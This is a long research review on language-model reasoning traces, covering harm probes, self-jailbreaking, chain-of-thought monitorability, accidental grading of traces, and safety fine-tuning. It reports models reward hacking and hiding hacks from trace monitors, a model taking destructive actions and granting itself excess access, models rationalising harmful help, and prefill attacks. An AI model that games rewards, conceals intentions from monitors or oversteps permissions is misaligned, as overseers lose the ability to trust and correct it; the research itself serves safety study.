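A less harmful answer didn't always come with less harmful reasoning. The team found seven requests for which two models' outputs got different harm ratings. In two of them, the model with the better rating had a larger share of harmful sentences in its reasoning trace, in one case 62.5% against 41.7%. Seven cases are very few, and even the better rating meant partial compliance with the request, but they illustrate how a developer who judges only the final answer could reward the more harmful reasoning.

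### Predicting the answer from the trace

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found that harmful text in a model's reasoning trace was a poor guide to whether its answer would be harmful. They gave open models harmful requests and tested how well people and programs could predict from the trace whether the answer would be safe. Some traces that looked safe led to harmful answers, and some that looked harmful led to refusals. A monitor that stopped a model whenever its reasoning looked harmful would therefore miss some harmful answers and block some refusals.

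When GPT-4.1-nano read the reasoning traces of one 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.52 on F1, which here measures how well it identified the safe answers. A probe on the model's internal activity scored 0.69, and random guessing in proportion to the share of safe answers scored 0.27. In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat seven graduate students and the larger GPT-4.1. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the trace. The probe's lead was less consistent elsewhere. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that larger model's outputs, a text classifier beat the probe on one of the two measures.

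The probe could also predict the answer before the trace was complete. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 0.5 before the trace began to between 0.75 and 0.8 at the end. Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor needs about half the trace to be reliable. They tested only models that had received no further safety training after learning to reason, and they caution that the link between internal activity and the answer may be only a correlation.

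Later work followed such a signal token by token. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested seven models and found that the trace and the answer disagreed on harmfulness in 3–12% of cases. A probe that read one token at a time was unstable. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimate of harm moved by an average of 0.26 from each token to the next. The team therefore combined the readings so far. If zᵢ is the list of numbers that the probe computes from token i, the combined reading at token t is

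zₜ* = max(z₁, z₂, …, zₜ),

where the maximum applies separately to each position in the list. A strong sign of harm early in the trace then still counts later, even if the most recent tokens look harmless.

The probes' AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Combining the readings raised the average from 0.72 to 0.925, while language models that read the written trace scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

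The probes had two weaknesses that these averages don't show. When a harmful answer followed a trace that would look safe to a human reader, the probes caught only about 40% of cases at a false alarm rate of 5%. A probe trained on one dataset could also fail on another. For one model, its AUROC fell to 0.31, which is worse than chance. A second classifier, which used the shape of the probe's readings over the whole trace, raised this to 0.93 after training on examples from the new dataset.

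### Recognising harm and helping anyway

A model can correctly describe a request as harmful and then justify helping with it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models that companies and researchers had trained to reason about subjects such as maths and programming. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before this training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards, although no user had tried to trick them.

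In 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the reasoning trace contained what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. The model assumed, with no basis in the request, that the user had an innocent purpose, such as doing research or writing a story. Such phrases didn't appear in the reasoning examples used to train one of the models, so that model hadn't simply copied them.

The models could still recognise harmful requests, correctly labelling 95–99% of them as unsafe when asked directly. More than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

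To look for an explanation, Yong and Bach used two directions inside one model, one for compliance and one for how harmful the request seemed. Reasoning training had made the model more inclined to comply even before it began writing the trace. In a sentence-by-sentence analysis of one trace, each guess at an innocent motive tended to lower the perceived harm and raise compliance. Steering the perceived harm back up could restore refusals. So the model could label a request unsafe when asked and still treat it as less harmful after generating excuses for it. Including just 50 examples of safety reasoning in training raised refusals above 95%.

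Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, using 2,000 prompts from a collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed came after the model had identified the risk, and for DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%. Each model usually overrode that judgement by assuming that a warning would make a harmful answer acceptable (over 55% of such cases) or by reinterpreting the user's motive (another 37–41%).

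These shares are higher than Yong and Bach's partly because the definitions differ. Mao and colleagues counted any unsafe answer that followed recognition, while Yong and Bach required a sentence that argued for helping. *HarmThoughts* found that most traces turn harmful without a nearby warning, which seems to conflict with both results, but Kakkar and colleagues checked only the previous five sentences. A model may acknowledge a risk at the start of a trace and return to the task much later.

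### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Recognizing harm and refusing can each occur without the other because models represent them separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's internal activity at the last token of the user's request with its activity at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds.

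At the end of the request, the activity grouped requests by whether they were harmful. A harmful request that the model went on to accept still resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, the activity grouped them by what the model was about to do, so the same request now resembled harmless ones that the model accepted. The team computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activity for harmful and harmless requests,

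v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless),

and compared it with a separate refusal direction. Steering along either one made the model refuse harmless requests.

To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which sounds more like a refusal. The harmfulness direction seems to affect how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction mainly affects how it responds.

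Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong, so the team built a detector that reads the harm signal directly. On one model, it caught 75% of the jailbreaks that relied on persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, caught 17.8%.

Later studies support the distinction but suggest that it is partial. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families, though the divergence between the two directions varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they diverged most in the late layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes the two as "partially distinct" in longer conversations, where the harm signal was usually the easier one to detect.

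*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* also reports that the harm signal remained after the models stopped refusing. The researchers fitted new probes after fine-tuning, so their result shows that the information was still present but does not show that the original safety mechanism survived.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal refusal signal through the reasoning traces of several models. For most of the trace, the signal was about as strong in poorly aligned models as in well-aligned ones. At the end, it dropped sharply in the poorly aligned models but little or not at all in the others. Removing the reasoning made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent, so the reasoning itself contributed to the poorly aligned models' failure to refuse.

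### Does the deliberation decide anything?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that whether a model would eventually refuse could be predicted from its internal activity at the first token of the reasoning trace, even though a trace that weighs whether to help can make the model seem undecided. The study covered four open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. A probe fitted to the activity predicted refusal with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. A similar classifier that saw only the text of the first token did little better than chance for most of the models, so the information came from the activity rather than the choice of word.

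The signal was weak while the model read most of the prompt, then rose sharply near the end of the prompt. This doesn't prove that the model had already decided. A legal expert might predict a verdict from the case file, and the judge could still reach it by careful reasoning. Ri and colleagues also point out that some requests are so clear that a model doesn't need to deliberate.

They therefore tested whether the rest of the trace could change the outcome. For each request, they wrote eight traces, cut each one off at various points, and sampled eight answers from each cut. If a share q of those answers are refusals, their measure of how open the outcome remains is

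4q(1 − q).

The measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With seven refusals out of eight, it is 4 × 7/8 × 1/8, or about 0.44. If each answer were a coin flip, the measure would average 0.875. After 20% of the trace, the actual average was already below 0.2 for every model.

Ri and colleagues also looked for places where a trace swung from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse. Only 15–34% of traces contained a swing. For each one, they sampled 100 answers from the trace as it stood before the swing and 100 from just after it, then calculated

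effect = s × (refusal rate after − refusal rate before),

where s is 1 for a swing towards refusal and −1 for a swing towards compliance. A swing towards refusal that raised the rate from 30% to 80% would have an effect of 0.5. Between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. When a swing did matter, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction that the text suggested, so the models do sometimes deliberate in a way that counts.

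Turning reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of requests. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three became more willing to comply with both, and the fourth refused both more often. Larger commercial models may behave similarly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that switching reasoning on changed the rate of explicit refusals by at most 1.5 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen models. In one of the Qwen models, reasoning changed how the model explained its refusals more than whether it refused. Refusals without a reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and refusals with an ethical reason rose from 75.4% to 82.9%.

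Evidence from tool use also suggests that models make some choices before they reason about them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Steering the model along the direction for that choice changed its behaviour in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and test. In its reasoning, the model then often justified the new choice instead of resisting it.

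Other experiments found that the trace had more influence on refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open models on 1,946 requests, including many on the border between harmful and harmless. For each request, they generated five traces and five answers from each trace. If one trace always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, the outcome could be predicted from the trace but not from the request alone. In all four models, fixing the trace made the answers to many requests much more consistent. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, likewise found that refusal in one reasoning model depended on both its internal activity and its written trace.

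These results are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. For most requests, the outcome may be largely settled before the trace begins, while for borderline ones it depends on which trace the model writes. But a trace can affect the answer without containing real deliberation. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' models, the opening sentence often settled the outcome in the most variable cases, and small differences in wording could change it. The model may have started in one direction almost at random and then continued that way. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about written safety policies, the outcome settled more gradually.

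Changing the reasons in a trace would give better evidence of deliberation. Researchers could take borderline requests whose outcome a probe can't predict and alter one relevant fact partway through the reasoning, such as whether the user owns the house they want to get into. If the model is weighing reasons, its answers should change when that fact changes, but not when researchers reword the sentence or alter an irrelevant detail. Reasoning should also make the model better at both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, but it didn't improve both in any of the four models Ri and colleagues tested.

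## Rewarding the answer and leaving the reasoning alone

A developer who finds a plan to deceive in a model's reasoning trace could penalise such traces in reinforcement learning until the model stops writing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they try not to do this. They grade what the model does but not the trace, because they want to be able to check the trace for signs of misbehaviour.

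Suppose a model can't fix a bug and writes in its trace, "I'll change the test so that it always passes." The developer can discourage the cheating by lowering the reward for changing the test. Lowering the reward for writing the sentence discourages only the admission, and the model may keep changing the test without mentioning it.

### OpenAI's explanation for o1

The policy goes back to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI hoped to read o1's traces for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. It wrote that for this to work, the model "must have freedom to express its thoughts in ...". OpenAI therefore ruled out training the trace to comply with company policy or to please users. But it did teach o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, so training still influenced the trace.

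OpenAI gave monitoring, user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding o1's traces from users. It taught the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

Hiding traces from users may make it easier to leave them ungraded. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from AI companies and research groups, warns that if users could read the traces, companies would face pressure to train them to look safe. But users could also report problems they found in the traces, so the paper recommends neither showing nor hiding them.

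The argument for leaving traces ungraded goes as follows:

1. A model works through hard problems in its trace, so the trace contains information about what it will do and why.
2. If the developer grades only the answer, two attempts with the same answer earn the same reward, whatever their traces contain. Training then gives the model no reason to hide a bad intention.
3. If the developer also grades the trace, the model can raise its score by leaving the intention out, without changing what it does.
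4. A trace that leaves out bad intentions can't help the developer catch them.
5. The developer should therefore grade the answer and use the trace only to learn what the model is doing.

Suppose a model passes a coding task 30% of the time when it works honestly and 90% of the time when it cheats, and a pass earns 1 point. If the developer grades only the result, cheating earns 0.9 points on average, whether or not the model mentions it in its trace. If the developer also subtracts 0.7 points whenever the model mentions cheating in its trace, open cheating earns only 0.2 points on average, less than the 0.3 for honest work, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 0.9.

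Leaving the trace alone doesn't make the model honest either, since cheating still gets three times as much reward as honest work. The developer also has to fix the task so that cheating no longer passes, and can use an open trace to find which tasks need fixing.

### How much a model has to write down

The first step of the argument depends on how hard the task is. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to the early layers only if the model writes a token and reads it back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the trace. They expect people to be able to read the trace, because pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

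On easier tasks, a model may write out its thoughts only out of habit, and training could change that habit. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms would require extended reasoning, but accept that some dangerous actions might not.

In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. It claims only that a model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a subject if it doesn't legibly discuss that subject in its trace. Models do get a small benefit from writing meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, so some computation happens that the text doesn't show. Anthropic considers this hidden computation much weaker than ordinary reasoning because it can't build one step on another in the same way.

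### Less mention of cheating, more cheating

In 2025, a team led by Bowen Baker at OpenAI studied the effects of grading traces. Korbak and colleagues cite this work when they warn that training directly on the trace may make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, published in May 2026, explains that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning could leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. OpenAI says its earlier research showed this can happen, and that it has avoided grading traces for this reason.

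Google later saw a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

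During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in cheating, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who judged progress by the vocabulary in the traces would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half.

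In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But Google was analysing an existing run rather than a designed experiment, so the two runs may have differed in other ways. The trace in the penalised run remained partly useful, because the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

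### Policies and accidents

In March 2026 OpenAI referred to an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its leading reasoning models. A post on its alignment blog says it aims to avoid "strong" direct pressure, which leaves more room for exceptions. OpenAI also promises to report how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from its models' traces, as long as such monitoring remains important to its safety strategy.

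In 2026 OpenAI discovered, using a new automated system, that graders had accidentally seen reasoning traces during the training of several released models. The models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy and began working on better ways to prevent such accidents.

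Anthropic says in its April risk update that it does not train against monitoring of reasoning traces or internal activity, but it lists two exceptions for Mythos Preview. Some of the fine-tuning data came from earlier models' transcripts, and the filters that selected it could read the traces. A technical error also exposed traces to the code that calculates rewards, and in some cases to preference models. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all in computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and technical tasks. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

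The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, describes two other incidents. In the first, a separate error exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's traces, less than 0.01%, mostly near the end of training. In the second, graders saw traces from Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

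Redwood estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by checking 100 random inputs to the grader. If 8% of the inputs contained traces, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For an error affecting 0.01% of inputs, the chance would be about 1%. Redwood therefore also suggests an automated test that changes only the trace and checks whether the score changes.

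Anthropic's problem continued in later models. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) estimates that information from the trace affected the reward in at least 2.7% of training episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic aims to bring the figure below 0.1% with new controls.

### How much damage a small accident can do

Redwood also reviewed a draft of OpenAI's findings, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI gave two main reasons for thinking the accident did little damage. Graders with access to the trace gave much the same scores as graders without it, and a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood mostly agreed, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

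The remaining concern is that a very small bias could matter in a very large training run. Small changes to a grader's instructions also change some of its scores, so OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the trace changed the score in 1% of cases. Redwood offered a rough upper estimate of what that could mean for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader scored 1.5% of its attempts. If training used 10 trillion tokens in total and the trace changed 1% of those scores, the number of tokens affected would be

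10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion.

OpenAI's monitorability score might not detect a change in something the model rarely writes. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. Even if it happened, Redwood expected the trace to reveal most attempts to take damaging actions. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad aims.

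OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model. The properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but thought that rare mentions of bad aims might disappear after much less training.

### How training on answers changes the trace

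A developer can keep every grader from seeing the trace and still change what the model writes there. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, an attempt at request x with trace r and answer a changes the model's internal numbers θ in proportion to

A × [∇ log p(r | x) + ∇ log p(a | x, r)].

A is how much better the answer scored than average. The first term in the brackets is the change to θ that would make the trace more probable, and the second is the change that would make the answer more probable. When an answer scores above average, training reinforces both the trace and the answer.

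This can put pressure on the trace even when A depends only on the answer. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to answers that sound certain and 0 to those that admit to guessing. Suppose also that the model admits to guessing in 60% of its answers when it has written "I'm guessing" in the trace, and in only 10% when it hasn't. Traces with the admission then earn an average of 0.4 points and the others earn 0.9, so training makes the admission rarer in the trace, even though the grader never sees the trace.

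Pressure on the answer can also spread to the trace because the same parameters θ produce both. Learning to avoid a phrase in answers changes θ, which may make the phrase less likely in the trace too. When researchers penalised a phrase in a model's ordinary output, the model also stopped writing it in its trace. The second step of OpenAI's argument is therefore too simple, because leaving the trace ungraded removes the most direct incentive to hide bad intentions but not every incentive.

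Redwood thinks this spillover may matter more than the accidents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them. One possible reason is that the models don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the answer, and sometimes reason in the answer. Greenblatt expects such pressure to change what models tend to write more than it improves their ability to think without writing.

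It is hard to tell from a finished model how much training pressure its traces were under. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its trace than any current model, and that Gemini models generally have more than OpenAI's. The accidental penalty can't explain this, because Google applied it in a small run outside production. Spillover might explain it, but so might other differences in training. A commenter on Redwood's post about Anthropic suggested comparing a model's control over its trace in areas the accident affected with its control in unaffected areas, such as software engineering. A difference would be evidence of lasting damage, though differences between the tasks could also explain it.

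Korbak and colleagues describe other indirect pressures. If people see a trace while they compare two answers, it may influence their choice, and a preference model trained on those choices can pass the influence on even if its input includes no traces. A penalty for long traces may lead a model to skip important steps. Redwood adds that a model fine-tuned on an earlier model's output may inherit that model's tendency to leave things out.

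Even reading traces only to find broken tasks can affect training over several rounds, because if the developer repairs each task where a model openly admits to cheating, the tasks where models cheat silently stay in use. Anthropic tries to limit this kind of problem by keeping its monitoring separate from the data it uses for repairs. When monitoring reveals a problem, researchers build a simple test that recreates it, then train on a third set of examples, separate from both the monitoring data and the test. They don't train on the monitors' verdicts, and they don't keep adjusting the repair until the monitors stop raising alarms.

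### Separate models for reasoning and answering

Some researchers have proposed using two models, so that training one to produce polished answers doesn't change the other's reasoning:

1. A reasoning model with internal numbers θ reads the request and writes a trace.
2. An answering model with its own internal numbers φ reads the request and the trace, and writes the answer.
3. A grader sees only the answer and gives one score for correctness and another for qualities such as politeness or safety.
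4. The developer uses the full score to train the answering model.
5. The developer either leaves the reasoning model unchanged or trains it only on correctness.

In a customer service system, for example, the reasoning model might write, "This customer is being a nuisance, and the refund period ended last week." The answering model could turn this into a polite explanation of the refund rules. A reward for politeness would change only φ, so it would not train the reasoning model to be more polite or to stop giving its real assessment.

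Using separate weights for the reasoning and the answer prevents the spread that comes from sharing weights. But training both models on the full score still puts pressure on the trace. In the guessing example, writing "I'm guessing" would lead to lower-scoring answers, so training would still push the reasoning model to leave it out. Step 5 removes this pressure by training the reasoning model without the score for how the answer looks.

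The experiment that penalised a phrase also tested using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, and this helped. The result is encouraging, but avoiding a phrase is much simpler than hiding a plan, and the experiment doesn't show whether the split would protect reasoning traces in a large commercial model.

The split also has drawbacks. The developer has to store two sets of weights and switch between them when the model stops reasoning and starts to answer. Training is harder too, because a wrong answer may come from bad reasoning or from an answering model that misused good reasoning. The reasoning model can't learn from its mistakes unless the developer trains it, but training it on correctness can still teach it to cheat on badly designed tasks.

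The answering model may also learn to do its own reasoning and ignore the trace, so the trace would reveal little about the answer. Researchers could check for this by altering a relevant step in the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. The developer would still need to monitor the trace, because an answering model trained to sound good could hide the reasoning model's bad intentions from the user. Training the answering model to report those intentions could teach the reasoning model to hide them if its own reward depended on the report.

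### Harmful detail in an ungraded trace

A developer who doesn't grade the reasoning trace accepts that it may contain instructions the model would refuse to put in an answer. A company that hosts the model can hide the trace or block dangerous text with a separate classifier. Neither measure changes what the model is rewarded for, as long as the company doesn't use the classifier's output as a reward.

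A developer who publishes the weights can't control whether users see the reasoning trace. For dangerous technical knowledge, filtering the pretraining data protects better than penalising the trace, because a model penalised for mentioning a weapons protocol may still know it. Filtering is less reliable against insults or crude remarks, so the developer of an open model may have to choose between offensive traces and traces that reveal less about what the model is doing.

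### Rehearsing bad aims

A more serious objection is that rewarding an answer can also reinforce the bad aim behind it. If a model plans to cheat and succeeds, reinforcement learning makes both the plan and the cheating more likely. For example, when OpenAI rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, some took on a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning traces.

The formula for reinforcement learning suggests that training on the answer alone reinforces a bad thought in the reasoning only if the thought helps the model earn reward. If a resentful remark has no effect on the answer, attempts that contain it earn the same average reward as those that don't, so training doesn't consistently encourage or discourage it. The main danger is a bad aim that leads to higher-scoring answers, which the developer can address by correcting the grader. But grading only the answer won't remove a bad aim the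 model learned in pretraining if that aim doesn't affect its score.

Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview shows how a developer can respond to bad behaviour without grading the model's reasoning. During early internal use, the model sometimes took destructive actions or gave itself more access than it should have had. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such actions. Some of these tasks began after the misbehaviour had happened, and in them the model learned to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse.

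The new tasks gave no reward for completing the work, so a model that secretly overstepped its permissions to finish a job would gain nothing from it. This approach works only if the developer can recognise the bad action, and it can't directly correct an aim that the model has not yet acted on.

### Traces that become unreadable

An ungraded trace might also stop making sense to people. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever text leads to a good answer, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained this way drifted from readable English. They expect the risk to grow as companies put more computing power into this training. Some proposed designs would let models reason at length in their internal activity, without writing any text.

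Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for this problem by replacing its reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so its success did not depend on a hidden meaning in the exact wording. This is good evidence for maths, but the model might write differently in other kinds of work. The test also doesn't show whether the trace is complete, since a paraphrase can't restore something the model never wrote down.

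A developer could reward readable traces, but that would mean grading the reasoning. Penalizing gibberish is less likely to train a model to hide bad intentions than penalizing it for admitting them, though a grader that judges clarity might also give higher scores to reasoning that sounds well behaved. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers measure monitorability throughout training and consider going back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability declines.

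They think a developer might reasonably train the reasoning trace directly if doing so made the model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

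## Training the reasoning itself

Some developers train the reasoning trace directly. They fine-tune a model on examples of good reasoning about harmful requests, or they start its trace with harmful reasoning and reward the model for recovering. Either way, they want to improve the model's behavior by improving its reasoning. Penalizing bad traces, by contrast, can teach a model to hide its cheating.

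### Teaching a model its safety rules

OpenAI trained its o1 models with a method that teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and how to apply them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model safety-related requests with the relevant policy in the prompt, so that the traces discuss the policy and apply it.
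3. A grader with access to the policies filters out the poor examples.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, traces and answers. The model learns to recall the policy without having it in front of it.
5. In reinforcement learning, the same grader provides a reward for responses that follow the policies.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-swapping code how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, works out that the user is trying to trick it, checks the policy on helping with crime and decides to refuse.

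Constitutional AI uses written principles to help produce training examples, but the model doesn't learn the principles themselves. Deliberative alignment teaches the model both the rules and how to reason from them to an answer. Penalizing bad reasoning traces doesn't teach the model either of these.

OpenAI found that o1 complied with fewer harmful requests than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless ones. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the method works well for following a content policy, but pointed out that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models that don't reason this way. His larger objection was that careful reasoning about rules helps only if a model already has good aims, because a model with bad aims could use the same skill to do the wrong thing more effectively.

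### Learning from another model's safe reasoning

Researchers have tried simpler versions on small open models. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first measured how closely traces and answers agree in safety. They gave DeepSeek's R1 models harmful requests from the StrongReject collection and rated each trace and answer separately. About 96% of safe traces led to safe answers, but so did 39% of unsafe ones. On jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the figures were 88% and 18%.

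To build a training set, the team took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and had a 70-billion-parameter R1 model respond to each one five times. They kept a prompt only if an automated classifier, Llama Guard, rated all five responses safe, then chose one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples with full reasoning traces.

Fine-tuning on SafeChain raised the share of safe responses to StrongReject from 36.4% to 53.4% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 46.6% to 62.3% in an 8-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning the smaller model on answers from GPT-3.5, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, raised its share to 95.2%. But this also cut its score on a hard coding test from 39.3% to 14.5%, while SafeChain left that score almost unchanged. The traces in SafeChain therefore seem to have done more to preserve the model's skills than to make it safe.

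Forcing the 7-billion-parameter model to skip its reasoning raised its share of safe responses from 36.4% to 99.7% without any training. But the model needs reasoning for hard problems, so a developer can't switch it off for everything, and switching it off only for harmful requests would require recognising them first.

Later tests of SafeChain were less favourable. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports a drop of about 20% in reasoning accuracy after SafeChain training, even when the training data included extra reasoning examples. In *THINKSAFE* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues usually found a much smaller drop in reasoning, but training Qwen3-4B on SafeChain raised its rate of harmful responses on StrongReject from 8.3% to 41.2%.

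### Examples the model writes itself

Lee and colleagues suspect that such problems arise when the examples differ too much from what the model would write itself. Their method, ThinkSafe, has the model produce its own examples:

1. The researchers put an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse.
2. The model writes a trace and an answer.
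3. Llama Guard discards any unsafe responses.
4. The researchers remove the instruction and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, together with its normal responses to harmless requests.

As in deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason without the prompt that first brought out the reasoning. Lee and colleagues use a formula to explain why a model's own responses should disturb it least:

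D(r‖p) = −log α + D(r‖p⁺).

Here p is the original model's distribution of responses to a request, α is the probability that a response passes the safety filter, and p⁺ is the distribution of the responses that pass. The target r is any distribution containing only passing responses, such as a larger model's safe responses. D measures how far apart two distributions are. Every safe target is at least −log α from p, and it is exactly that far only when r equals p⁺, meaning that the model trains on its own safe responses. The refusal instruction shifts those responses somewhat, so ThinkSafe comes close to this minimum only if the shift is small.

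The instruction is necessary because filtering alone leaves few of the requests that the model most needs to practise in the training set. Under SafeChain's rule, a request that the model handles safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of being kept, while one that it handles safely half the time has a 3% chance.

On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-4B's harmful responses from 38.21% to 9.63%. The model's average score on four maths and science tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. The same classifier filtered the training examples and judged the HarmBench responses, so part of the drop in harmful responses may come from the model learning what that classifier accepts.

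Lee and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the refusals and trained the models again. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model's average rate of harmful responses and needless refusals was 33.7% without the reasoning, compared with 19.1% with it. In the smallest Qwen3 model, removing the reasoning slightly lowered this rate. ThinkSafe relies on safety knowledge from earlier training, so it may not work on a model that lacks this knowledge.

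### How a bad opening misleads a model

Training on good examples may not prepare a model for a reasoning trace that has already gone wrong. An attacker can create such a trace with a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's reasoning or answer that the model must continue.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five DeepSeek models and made the other four continue from them. On 313 harmful requests, the four models' average share of safe answers fell from about 58% to 37%, a relative drop of 36.4%. The largest model had been the safest, but its share fell the most, from 72% to 35%. Openings from the largest model made the others safer, raising the least safe model's share from 14% to 51%.

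Reasoning models may be able to recognise bad reasoning and still follow it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of unhelpful text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and reasoning that contains mistakes. With an unrelated question, the trace for a problem about polynomials might begin by discussing photosynthesis.

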